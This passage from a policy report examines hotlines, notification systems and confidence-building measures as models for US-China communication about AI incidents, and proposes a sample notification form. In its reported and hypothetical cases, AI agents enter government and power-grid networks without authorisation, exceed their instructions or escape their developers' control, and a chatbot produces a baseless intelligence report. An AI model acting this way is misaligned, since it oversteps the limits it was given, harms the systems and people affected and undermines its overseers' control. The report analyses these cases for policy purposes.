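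The exchanges were also faster than other sources of information. A Soviet intelligence officer had lunch with an American official that day to find out how the United States would react if Soviet forces intervened, but by then it was too late for the answer to affect the decision. Earlier in the week, the Soviet government had been slower than the line. Its leaders agreed on the text of one message at a meeting that ended at about three in the morning, but Kosygin did not send it for another ten hours.

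By the next Arab-Israeli war, in October 1973, ordinary diplomatic channels had become faster than the hotline. Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, count 30 messages between President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that month, 22 of them through ordinary channels. An official American history attached to the *Memorandum of Understanding* records that the two governments used the hotline in this war too, but gives no details. The two leaders knew each other well from summits and years of letters. Even so, on 24 October the Soviet Union threatened to intervene alone and the United States raised the alert level of its forces, an escalation that a shortage of messages can't have caused.

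The 2020 article suggests that leaders kept using the hotline as a symbol, even if its speed no longer mattered. A leader who writes on it asks the other to trust the message for the length of the crisis, even though their governments distrust each other. This works only if both leaders think there is a crisis and keep the exchange private. Nixon and Brezhnev already had a good personal relationship, so they needed the hotline less.

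### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States has tried to build similar links with China. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, trace them back to a presidential telephone line announced in 1998. In February 2008 the two armed forces agreed on a defence telephone link, and in 2015 they added video calls. They had agreed in 2014 to notify each other of major military activities, and they chose this link for those notices. A line for cybercrime followed in 2016. The table, drawn mainly from Freeman and McFarland's account, shows what happened in six tense episodes.

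| Year | Episode | What happened when Washington tried to make contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Jiang Zemin refuses President Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | A US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledges American radio messages, then ignores them |
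| 2020 | Beijing fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley, the senior US military officer, reaches his counterpart and reassures him |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | Neither Milley nor the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, can reach a counterpart |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory | The defence minister, Wei Fenghe, declines Austin's call |

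The presidential line existed in 1999 and 2001, but the defence link did not, so the defence link cannot have failed then. The British magazine Geographical quotes an American official who, apparently during the 2001 crisis, found a Chinese counterpart on a trip to Argentina and persuaded the Argentines to take a telephone to him at a barbecue. The balloon affair was a clearer failure, because American officials thought the defence link was meant for exactly this kind of event. China's defence ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

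In the one success, Milley reportedly told his counterpart, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." Washington had learned that Beijing was worried partly through track-two dialogue, talks between experts of different countries who do not speak for their governments. Freeman and McFarland think China answered in 2020 because it believed an attack might be close and wanted to know what the Americans intended, whereas it had no such fear in 2023 after the balloon was shot down. This is a plausible reading of two cases. If it is right, Beijing is most likely to answer when the danger is greatest.

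### Why Beijing distrusts hotlines

Carla Freeman, who directs a foreign policy institute at Johns Hopkins University, and Alison McFarland attribute part of the silence to the Chinese chain of command. American officers below the top can often make decisions during a crisis. In the Chinese system, orders flow down more easily than information flows up, and a junior official who talks to a foreign government risks being accused of foreign influence. Subordinates therefore wait for the top leaders to agree on a response, which can take days. Victor Cha, an American scholar quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, adds that Chinese officers do not want to be blamed for a mistake or to deliver bad news.

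The procedure for contact is also slow for a hotline. China has 48 hours to respond when Washington says it wants to talk about an incident, according to a report that Geographical cites.

Beijing also objects to hotlines on principle. Freeman and McFarland use the phrase "seatbelts for speeders" to describe how Chinese leaders see them. On this view, a navy that expects to explain itself by telephone will send its ships closer to China's coast, much as a driver who feels protected drives faster. Fortune (2023) describes the same suspicion, that Americans want hotlines so they can talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation. By this reasoning, Chinese generals who answer the calls also help make US patrols near China seem normal.

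The argument resembles the worry that insurance makes people careless, but Freeman and McFarland report it as a belief and give no evidence that American patrols became bolder after 2008. It is also not the only reason for China's reluctance. They note that Chinese strategists treat a crisis partly as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which quick reassurance would waste. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that a weaker power cannot safely be as open as a stronger one. China does see some uses for hotlines. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* lists safety, a reputation for responsibility and a chance to influence how others see events.

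The seatbelt objection, that hotlines encourage recklessness, is stronger for AI in one respect. Carelessness causes some AI accidents, and a developer that expects its government to smooth things over may spend less on containing its agents. The objection is weaker in that either side could have to explain an AI incident, whereas naval patrols near China leave the Americans to explain themselves. The attacker who broke into South Korea's banks this autumn reportedly used a Chinese model, and Beijing may one day want to explain quickly that it had nothing to do with a similar attack in America. Governments could reduce the carelessness problem by expecting any caller who blames a malfunction to report later what it has changed.

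### The case for an AI hotline

Ruhl gives two examples of calls that might be worth making. In one, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington wants to tell the Chinese armed forces that the drone's actions are unintended. In the other, China learns that a civilian laboratory in a third country has lost control of a model that is accumulating money on the stock markets and trying to enter systems linked to critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing might have only minutes to work together. Lonergan (2026) reports in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the White House describes the channel the two governments agreed on in September as one for "SI incidents" (SI stands for super intelligence).

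A hotline helps in such cases only if four premises hold:

- The caller knows what happened.
- Someone with authority answers.
- The message arrives in time.
- The message is authentic.

Johnson knew roughly what had happened to the *Liberty* when he wrote to Kosygin, and the operators of a stray drone would probably soon know that they had lost control of it. But when a civilian AI agent causes an incident, the government that would make the call may not know about it. The US government could not have called Australia about the Medicare break-in on the day it happened, because OpenAI had not noticed it.

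AI can also mislead the person making the call. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), retells a CNN report about a near miss in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources; the Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. If the boarding had gone ahead, an American official might have called Beijing and, in good faith, defended the operation with false information.

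A first message can be useful without a full explanation. A government can often establish whether it ordered an action before it knows what a machine did, and it can say which facts it is still checking. Johnson's message about the *Liberty* was useful mainly because it explained what American forces were about to do, which Johnson knew for certain. But if a company's agent is involved, a government must quickly check with intelligence agencies that may not want to answer before it can say even "we did not order this."

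China's record makes the premise about authority doubtful, and AI makes the problem worse because the right person to reach might be a general, a cyber regulator or an engineer at a company. One remedy is a lower-level line. India and Pakistan have one between the officers who direct their military operations, and in 2016 the United States and Russia set one up between the centres that managed their air operations over Syria. Miller found that the Syrian line was used regularly. Technical staff could use a similar line for AI to ask whether a drone was still under control, or to pass on the address of a server that an agent was operating from, without discussing who was to blame.

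Freeman and McFarland also support Ruhl's proposal for a text line on which the recipient can acknowledge a message without replying. A Chinese duty officer could then confirm that a warning had arrived while the leadership was still deciding what to say. The sender would learn more than from an unanswered telephone call, but not much more, since the crew of the ship that seized the underwater drone in 2016 also acknowledged the American messages. Staff on a lower-level line would run the same risk of being accused of foreign influence unless China's leaders authorised the contacts in advance. Failing that, Washington could try go-betweens, though they are unlikely to be quick. China has often used them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2024), an American non-profit.

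Specialists disagree about how often the two sides should practise using a hotline. Chen (2023), in *A Crisis in Communication*, thinks that it should be kept for true emergencies and that trust has to come first. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. The Washington–Moscow hotline combined regular practice with use in emergencies. Its operators exchanged Shakespeare and dictionary pages every hour, so they would have noticed a fault, while the leaders saved the line for serious occasions.

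### Exchanges faster than any call

Military writers in both countries expect AI to speed up combat until people can no longer follow it, which Chinese experts call "battlefield singularity" and Western ones "hyperwar". Two drone swarms, or an AI agent and the automated defences of the network it has entered, could make hundreds of moves while an official was still looking for the right person to call. No hotline could interrupt such a fight, given that six hotline messages took three hours in 1967.

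Governments usually decide on retaliation more slowly than machines act, though. If few wars begin without leaders' authorisation, as the Center for a New American Security observed, there will often be an interval between the damage done by machines and ministers' choice of response. A message that arrives in that interval can still prevent a war. If a government allows its AI systems to retaliate without human approval, the interval disappears and a faster line would not help. The remedy would be to keep people in charge of the decision to retaliate.

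Two governments could save time by agreeing on messages and their translations in advance. A message about stray drones might state that the sender has lost control of the aircraft, that they are unarmed, and that the sender will not treat their destruction as an attack. The duty officer would add a position and a time, and could send the message within a minute or so. The destroyer's captain in the earlier example, with a dozen drones approaching, might receive it before having to decide whether to fire.

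But a prepared message can be wrong by the time it is sent. Kosygin's first message of the Six-Day War mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. Simon and Simon think Soviet leaders had drafted it before the war began, though they allow that the leaders may have been badly informed. The message also lacked urgency, and they suspect Moscow was stalling. Similarly, an officer should confirm that a drone is unarmed before sending a standard message that says so.

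Speed also has drawbacks. Schelling warned of "the mischievous influence of haste", and the Soviet officer's lunch in 1967 is a small example. After an AI incident, the information that takes longer to arrive might be the server logs that show whether an agent was stealing secrets or only looking for statistics. It is therefore sensible to send a short holding message at once and explain later.

### Faked and compromised messages

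AI can now imitate a leader's voice and face, so a telephone or video call is weaker proof of who is speaking than it was in 2015, when the two armed forces added video to their link. Informal contacts are the most vulnerable to such imitation. In 2018 President Donald Trump said he had given the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, a direct telephone number. Miller described this as a private hotline with none of the protections of a formal one.

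The designers of the 1963 line had much less reason to fear impostors, but their precautions guard against them well. A forger would have needed access to the circuit and the code tapes, and imitating Khrushchev's voice would have been useless because the line carried text. Modern encryption can replace the tapes. It shows that a message came from the right terminal, but not that the sender was authorized or that no intruder had taken over the terminal. An attacker who wanted a crisis might also find it easier to block the line than to fake a message, leading each side to conclude that the other was refusing to talk.

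The usual answer to both dangers is a second route. The recipient of a surprising message can ask for confirmation over separate equipment, much as the Tangier radio circuit backed up the cable. Confirmation takes time, so it suits a threat or an admission better than a warning about a drone seconds away.

Existing hotlines may not survive a war. In 1991, the Australian strategist Desmond Ball judged that the Washington-Moscow line would fail during a large nuclear exchange, when the two governments would need it most. The Institute for Security and Technology's CATALINK initiative aims to create a resilient global communications system that states could rely on to prevent a conflict or keep it from growing. CATALINK is also meant to connect more than two countries. This would matter in Ruhl's example of a laboratory in a third state, because a line between Washington and Beijing would not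 reach the government best placed to switch the model off.

CATALINK's working group on crisis communications, formed in October 2023, was still asking a year later whether states should use such a system before, during or after a crisis. A hardened network would make messages harder to block or forge, but it would not ensure that the recipient answers or that the sender tells the truth.

### What studies of hotlines have found

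Miller lists more than a dozen pairs of states with hotline agreements, and all but Greece and Turkey include at least one nuclear-armed state. An agreement does not always produce a working line. India and China announced a hotline in 2010 but then failed to settle the details. By 2020, an analyst had described the line between India's and Pakistan's foreign ministries as moribund. Military and working-level lines tend to be used more than those between leaders. North and South Korea have used their line daily, except when they cut it off during periods of tension.

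Leaders have also used hotlines to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger wrote that he helped draft a hotline message to Moscow during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure", and President Jimmy Carter claimed to have sent his toughest message over the line after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Miller concludes that a hotline can calm or inflame a crisis depending on what leaders send through it, but he still considers it worth having as insurance.

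It is much harder to establish whether hotlines have prevented any wars. Simon and Simon knew of 11 episodes in which the superpowers used their hotline during the Cold War, but in 2017 scholars had ready access only to the messages from the Six-Day War. On that evidence, they could only partly support Johnson's claim that the line had eased tensions. Their 2020 article was more favourable, but it examined two crises that they chose knowing the superpowers had managed them successfully, and it relied heavily on Western records of Soviet behaviour. Studying only successes cannot show how often hotlines fail, though it is, as they say, a reasonable way to develop a theory.

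Leaders who want to avoid war are the most likely to use a hotline, so a crisis that ends peacefully after an exchange of messages might have ended peacefully anyway. Ruhl points out that nobody can observe how past crises would have gone without the hotline, and that most crisis messages remain secret. In 1983 Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, called the hotline "invaluable in major crises", and his opinion carries some weight because he had access to the secret record.

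This evidence justifies setting up an AI hotline, which would cost very little compared with a war, but not relying on one. For the United States and China, the unanswered calls are probably a better guide to how a hotline would work than the Cold War is. Freeman and McFarland advise Washington to keep negotiating such links without expecting Beijing to answer.

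## Standing notification systems: nuclear, health and cyber

An officer who has to compose a warning from scratch during an emergency will lose time and may leave out what the other side most needs to know. Notification systems settle most of this beforehand. Each has four parts:

- a trigger, the event that obliges a state to send a message
- a deadline
- a form, which lists what the message must contain
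- a receiving office, which somebody staffs at all hours

States have used such systems for missile launches, nuclear accidents, epidemics and computer intrusions, and each part has failed somewhere.

### The centres in Washington and Moscow

On 15 September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to each open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC). The idea came from a working group under US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who wanted centres where the two sides would also discuss nuclear doctrine and deal with nuclear terrorism. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) explains that the Soviet negotiators insisted on a narrower role. The centres became offices for exchanging the messages that other agreements require.

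The American centre belongs to the State Department and the Russian one to the defence ministry. *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023) describes a windowless room on the State Department's fifth floor where a handful of officers are on duty at any time. The centre has two back-up sites, and its lines to Russia run over satellites and undersea cables. The two staffs contact each other every two hours to test the connection. When a notification arrives, an officer translates it and sends it to the agencies that need it.

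Negotiators agree on the format of each type of message in advance, which speeds up translation. Gottemoeller, who was the chief American negotiator of the New START nuclear treaty, and Zhukov point out that this also in effect authorises the messages beforehand, so nobody has to ask a superior for permission to send one. This could help with Chinese officers, who tend to wait for their leaders' approval. But Gottemoeller and Zhukov warn that China's government is not used to routine messages that nobody senior supervises.

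The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. In 2022 it sent 1,182 notifications under New START and received 891, or between five and six a day in total. These numbers show that the staff get constant practice, unlike the users of a leaders' hotline. As Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede, they don't prove that the centres have made nuclear war less likely.

The US and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres can also carry messages that no treaty requires. A protocol to the 1987 agreement lets either side send them "as a display of good will". On 11 September 2001, the attack on the Pentagon cut the usual military link to Moscow just as the United States was raising the alert level of its forces. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, told the Russian defence ministry about the alert through the US centre, adding, "This is not directed at Russia."

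### Launch notices and the end of New START

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union began using the centres to notify each other of missile launches. Their agreement, *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (1988), covers any launch of either type of missile. The launching state must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down. The notice is valid for four days, and a state that postpones the launch within that period or cancels it does not have to send another.

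The form is designed to protect secrets. For a submarine launch, the sender names only a body of water or a quadrant covering about a quarter of an ocean, and can make the stated impact area as large as it likes. The recipient can then recognise a test without being able to find the submarine. In an AI notification, the sender could similarly disclose that an agent ran on a commercial cloud service in its country without naming the data centre.

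New START, which limited U.S. and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Most of its notifications had already ended. Russia stopped sending them in 2023, and the U.S. State Department (2025) says the United States began withholding its own on 1 June that year. American officials told Hammer that Russian messages of all kinds would probably fall to less than a tenth of their 2019 level.

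Two kinds of notice survive between the United States and Russia, one for missile launches and one for major strategic exercises. In March, just after an American missile test, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the 1988 agreement on launch notices "is working" (B92's *Moscow admits*, 2026). In August the Russian foreign ministry confirmed that it was still sending launch notices to the United States on a reciprocal basis (RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет*, 2026). The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) requires each side to give at least 14 days' notice of one major heavy-bomber exercise a year.

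The launch notices survive partly because negotiators took them out of the draft of a larger arms treaty in May 1988 and signed them separately (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, *Mitigating Miscalculation*, 2026). They therefore did not lapse when the arms treaties did. A United Nations advisory board likewise concluded that confidence-building measures weaken when the agreements they are tied to end (United Nations, *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters*, 2026). This is a good reason to keep AI incident notices separate from any treaty limiting AI weapons, and from bargaining over computer chips.

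More ambitious plans have done worse. In 2000 Washington and Moscow agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would share data from their early-warning systems around the clock. It never opened, because the two sides disagreed over missile defence, funding, liability and tax. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail. A plan for the United States and China to monitor each other's AI models in real time would clearly be broad and intrusive.

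Even a modest agreement can require notification of the wrong events. India and Pakistan notify each other of ballistic missile tests but not cruise missile tests, and their agreement on accidents concerns nuclear weapons. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan, and acknowledged the accident only 48 hours later, at a press conference. An AI agreement that covered only "autonomous weapons" would have a similar gap, because it would miss an AI agent built for office work that broke into a defence ministry's network. Basing the notification requirement on what the system did would be safer.

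When states have not agreed on a deadline or form for launch notices, they can end up arguing even when notice is given, as happened after China's test of 6 July 2026. A Chinese submarine launched what appeared to be a ballistic missile towards the Pacific, Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* reported. China has no launch agreement with the United States and has not joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement with 145 participating states. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed receiving notice from China, but the State Department complained that it came only a few hours ahead and contained too little detail, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*. On 11 August, 41 governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches in a statement published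 by the Latvian Foreign Ministry.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. They had arranged for the Norwegian foreign ministry to notify neighbouring countries on 21 December of a launch window from 15 January to 10 February, according to the Nuclear Museum. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the notice went to the Russian foreign ministry but, for reasons still unknown, never reached the defence ministry. Russia's early-warning radar crews did not expect a launch. Norway had fired 607 research rockets since 1962, but this one, a Black Brant XII, was much bigger than the others and about the size of an American Trident missile. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase.

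Accounts differ on how dangerous this was. Gottemoeller and Zhukov call it perhaps one of the closest nuclear calls ever. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) gives a less alarming account, in which officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake and stood down. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported the next day that the rocket had flown away from Russia. Retellings have probably exaggerated the danger, but nobody disputes that the radar crews had not received the notice.

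Norway had sent its notice five weeks early, which was enough time, but the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass it on to the radar operators who needed it. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the Russian NRRC would have got the notice to the right people, which is plausible because the centre is part of the defence ministry. The notice itself may also have been at fault. Some officials may have seen the letter and assumed it was about another small rocket, in which case a line saying "larger than any previous launch from this site" would have helped. The launch window of almost four weeks also made it harder to connect the notice with what appeared on the radar. In January 1999 Norway gave notice of another research launch, and a Russian military spokesman calmly announced that radars had tracked it and that it posed no threat (Jamestown Foundation, 1999).

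OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in had a similar problem, since it went to an inbox for public tips. Testing the line every two hours would not reveal such a fault, because the test only reaches the receiving office. Governments would have to run exercises in which a practice warning reaches a radar operator, or the engineer on duty at a power company.

### Nuclear accidents after Chernobyl

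A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Other countries found out on 28 April, after radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, where staff first suspected a leak at their own plant. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that oversees civilian nuclear power.

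The convention applies to accidents that release radioactive material, or are likely to, and that could affect safety in another country. The state where the accident happens must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, but the convention sets no time limit in hours. The message gives the time, place and nature of the accident, the facility involved, the likely course of events, details of the release, the weather and any measures to protect the public. It also gives the "assumed or established cause". The word "assumed" lets a government report what it suspects before its investigators have finished.

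The duty covers privately owned plants, since the convention applies to facilities of "persons or legal entities" under a state's jurisdiction or control. It does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, which states may choose to report. An AI agreement could similarly make notification compulsory for civilian systems and voluntary for weapons, but the two would be harder to separate because the same model may be used in both.

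The convention cannot make a government admit to an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, in amounts too small to harm people there. No state reported a release. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear complex, and Russia denied it. As in 1986, other countries detected a release that the responsible state had not reported. An AI agent leaves no comparable physical trace, and a country whose network it has entered may have only its own computer logs as evidence.

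### Four questions about an epidemic

Health officials have a harder time deciding what to report, because the next dangerous disease may be one that nobody has seen before. Until 2005 the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's (WHO's) binding rules on the spread of disease, required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, a new respiratory disease that began in China in 2002, was not on the list. The revised regulations ask four questions about an event:

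- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A government that answers yes to any two of the questions must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event. For smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus and new types of human influenza, it must report even a single case without going through the questions. Each country has an office that the WHO can reach at any time. The WHO can also act on reports from doctors, journalists or other governments. It then asks the country concerned to confirm them, and the country must give a first reply within 24 hours.

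COVID-19 tested these rules. Doctors in Wuhan noticed an unusual pneumonia in late December 2019. The WHO learned of it on 31 December from a notice on the city health commission's website and from a disease-monitoring service, and asked China for confirmation the next day. China provided information on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by about 3 January, but no one published it until 11 January, when a team led by a Shanghai scientist did so without official permission. Chinese authorities confirmed on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people.

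The 24-hour rule had a weakness here. The 24 hours begin when a government completes its assessment, so officials who do not want to report can keep assessing. The WHO could not impose penalties, and it had no right to send inspectors without China's consent. However, its power to ask questions based on unofficial reports led to the first exchange within days, which would have been much harder under the old rules.

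Governments also have reasons to fear reporting promptly. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned travel from southern Africa. A state that reported an AI incident might likewise see other countries ban its companies' models, so an AI agreement should include some protection for states that report. For example, the recipients could promise not to impose trade restrictions based on a first report alone.

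### Cyber lines and directories

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three links for cyber incidents. Their computer emergency teams would exchange technical data, their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry urgent questions about serious incidents, and a telephone line would connect a White House official with one at Russia's Security Council. On 31 October 2016 the United States used the second link to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. The warning was a complaint about a deliberate act, and sending it over the link had little effect on what Russia did.

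Traffic has been light since then. Figures that Gottemoeller and Zhukov obtained show 26 cyber messages at the American centre from 2017 to 2022, compared with almost 12,900 under New START. The 26 include messages under a separate arrangement among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The United States first used that arrangement for SolarWinds, the 2020 intrusion into American agencies through a tampered software update, which Washington later blamed on Russia, also an OSCE member. The centre was still handling notices of international cyber incidents in December 2024, according to Gamberini (2024), in *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)*.

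The United States and China agreed in September 2015 to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, and added a hotline for requests that stalled. Regular talks lapsed after 2017, and neither government has said much about how it used the line. In May 2024, states at the UN opened a global directory where each can name a diplomat and a technical expert to contact about a cyber incident. More than 100 have joined, and the UN sends test messages to see whether the contacts answer. There is little public evidence so far that states have relied on the directory in a serious incident.

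| System | Trigger | Deadline | Form | Receiving office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russia launch notices | Launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile | At least 24 hours before | Date, launch area, impact area | The other side's NRRC |
| Nuclear accident convention | Release of radioactive material that could affect another country | "Forthwith" | Time, place, cause, release, weather | National contact points and the IAEA |
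| International Health Regulations | Two yes answers out of four | 24 hours after assessment | Test results, cases, deaths, source, measures taken | WHO |
| US–Russia cyber link | A serious incident, in the sender's judgement | None made public | None made public | The other side's NRRC |
| UN cyber directory | None | None | None required | Each state's named contacts |

The cyber arrangements have offices to receive notifications, but states have few obligations to send them. This is probably deliberate. A state doesn't mind announcing a missile test, which others will see anyway, but the state that knows most about a cyber intrusion is often the one that ordered it. AI accidents should be easier to report than espionage because the sender has no operation to protect. But an intelligence agency that has used AI agents to map a rival's power grid will not report it.

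### The health questions and the Medicare break-in

The health questions suit AI because officials can answer them before they know the cause of an event, but the questions need some adapting. The question about travel and trade is about how other governments are likely to react, and the closest equivalent for AI is whether another government might interpret the event as an attack.

| Adapted question | Answer for the Medicare break-in |
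|---|---|
| Could the event seriously harm people or essential services? | No. The server held summary statistics and supported a public website. |
| Is it unusual or unexpected? | Yes. The model took steps that its developer had not authorised. |
| Has it crossed a border, or could it? | Yes. An American company's agent entered an Australian government server. |
| Could another government take it for a hostile act? | Unlikely between allies, but quite possible between rivals. |

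The answer to two of the questions is clearly yes, so the United States would have had to notify Australia. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The health regulations allow 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to report it. If OpenAI had told the US government immediately, Australia would have heard by about 15 August, nearly four weeks before the company's email.

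The hypothetical drone swarm failure also meets the test, because it is unexpected and looks hostile. The Hugging Face incident was unexpected but meets none of the test's other criteria.

The second question is less useful once incidents become common. After so many incidents involving OpenAI's agents, an official might reasonably have stopped calling them unusual by October. The Medicare break-in would then score one between allies, and governments would no longer have to report it, just as break-ins were becoming common. The health regulations avoid this problem by listing diseases that governments must always report. A list for AI could include unauthorised entry by an AI agent into another state's government, military or power networks, and loss of control over an armed system outside the owner's territory. Officials would then apply the four questions to incidents not on the list.

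### A specimen AI notification

No state has published a form for AI incidents. The sample form below is for the hypothetical power-grid intrusion. In this example, a software firm deployed the agent for a different task, and the firm's home government is writing to the victim's government.

| Field | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Message | First report, urgent. Acknowledge within 15 minutes. |
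| 2. Times (UTC) | Entry about 03:10. Company noticed 05:40. This government informed 06:05. Sent 06:35. |
| 3. System | Civilian AI agent, operated by a private company in our territory. |
| 4. Where it went | Control network of one power company in your territory. Addresses attached. |
| 5. What it did | Entered without permission (confirmed). Changed equipment settings (confirmed). Copied passwords (being checked). |
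| 6. Control | Company stopped the agent at 05:55 (confirmed). No other copies running (being checked). |
| 7. Cause | Assumed: the agent exceeded its instructions during a commercial task. |
| 8. Government role | Armed forces: did not order this. Intelligence agencies: being checked. |
| 9. Advice | Restore settings from before 03:10. Block the attached addresses. Keep all logs. |
| 10. Assurance | We will not treat your blocking or disabling this agent as a hostile act. |
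| 11. Contacts | Duty officer, and an engineer at the company, both available now. |
| 12. Next report | By 09:00, or at once if any entry above proves wrong. |

Most of the entries can come from fixed lists the two governments have translated in advance, so an officer could complete the form in minutes. The term "assumed" cause in field 7 comes from the nuclear convention. The labels "confirmed" and "being checked" help prevent errors like the one about credentials in OpenAI's email to Services Australia. If the email had labelled the credentials claim "being checked", the Australians would have known to change their passwords.

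The half-hour between the company's report and the message is a guess at how quickly a well-prepared office could send it. A 24-hour limit works for missile tests and epidemics, and would be fine for the Medicare case, but it would be far too slow for this one. A one-hour limit, counted from when the sending government learns of the event, seems demanding but possible for events on the compulsory list. China already sets a one-hour limit for its own critical infrastructure operators.

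Field 8 will cause the most trouble. Ministers will read it first because they want to know whether they are under attack. But if a government truthfully writes "did not order this" after every accident, leaving the field blank on a later occasion amounts to admitting that it did order the action. Some governments will therefore refuse to include the field, and others will lie in it. One compromise is to make it optional in the first report and rely on field 10, which contains a commitment the recipient can test by switching the agent off and seeing whether the sender objects.

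The receiving office should have both the power company's engineers and the defence ministry on its distribution list before an incident, because the engineers need fields 4 and 9 of the form immediately and the ministry needs fields 8 and 10.

### When the information sits with companies

In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) raises a more basic objection on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. The NRRC works because the state sends notices about its own actions. The armed forces that launch a missile know when it will fly and where it will land. With frontier AI, private companies hold the knowledge. American law regulates them lightly, and some recent break-ins became known only because the companies chose to report them. Al-Sayed concludes that an NRRC for AI would be "pointless" unless governments also regulated the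 companies, and adds that talks between states can distract from developers' responsibility for their failures.

The first part of this is right about most civilian incidents, but other notification systems already depend on private information. The nuclear accident convention covers commercial power plants, and the health regulations depend on what doctors and private laboratories find. The NRRC itself handles messages under the Chemical Weapons Convention, including 199 in 2022. That treaty requires governments to declare private chemical plants, and the United States can do so because a 1998 law makes the companies report. These examples are consistent with Al-Sayed's argument and show that her condition can be met, because in each of them domestic law, or at least a well-organised public service, gets the information to the government.

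Governments can also report whether their own agencies were involved, which no company can do. Even a state with no AI law could usefully report this once it learned of the event, if necessary from the victim. For military systems, the armed forces often hold the records themselves, so the original NRRC model fits quite well.

Her worry about responsibility is harder to answer. The 1987 protocol keeps NRRC messages confidential unless both sides agree otherwise, and a company might welcome governments handling its worst mistakes quietly. One safeguard would be to require the developer to report separately to its regulator, so that the confidential notice never replaces the legally required report. Australians learned of the Medicare break-in from their prime minister, and a diplomatic channel should not have prevented that disclosure.

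Company reporting would do little for open-weight models, where the victim may be the first to know of an intrusion and may not know who is responsible. For these cases, governments could use a second, shorter form to request information, based on the WHO's power to ask a government about unofficial reports. The requesting government would give the time of the intrusion, the addresses it came from and the model the victim suspects, and ask whether the other government knows of the activity and can stop it. The other government would have to acknowledge the request within minutes and give a first answer within an agreed number of hours, even if only to say that it was looking into the matter.

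## Confidence-building measures: rules for encounters and voluntary openness

Hotlines and notification systems carry messages about a particular event. Confidence-building measures (CBMs) begin before any such event. They do not limit a state's weapons, but they make its normal conduct familiar enough that other states are less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Puscas for the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), traces the term to a 1975 conference in Helsinki, where 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities and to invite observers.

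In a report for CNAS (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists in military technology, listed four kinds of CBM:

- sharing information
- inspections and observers
- "rules of the road" for military operations
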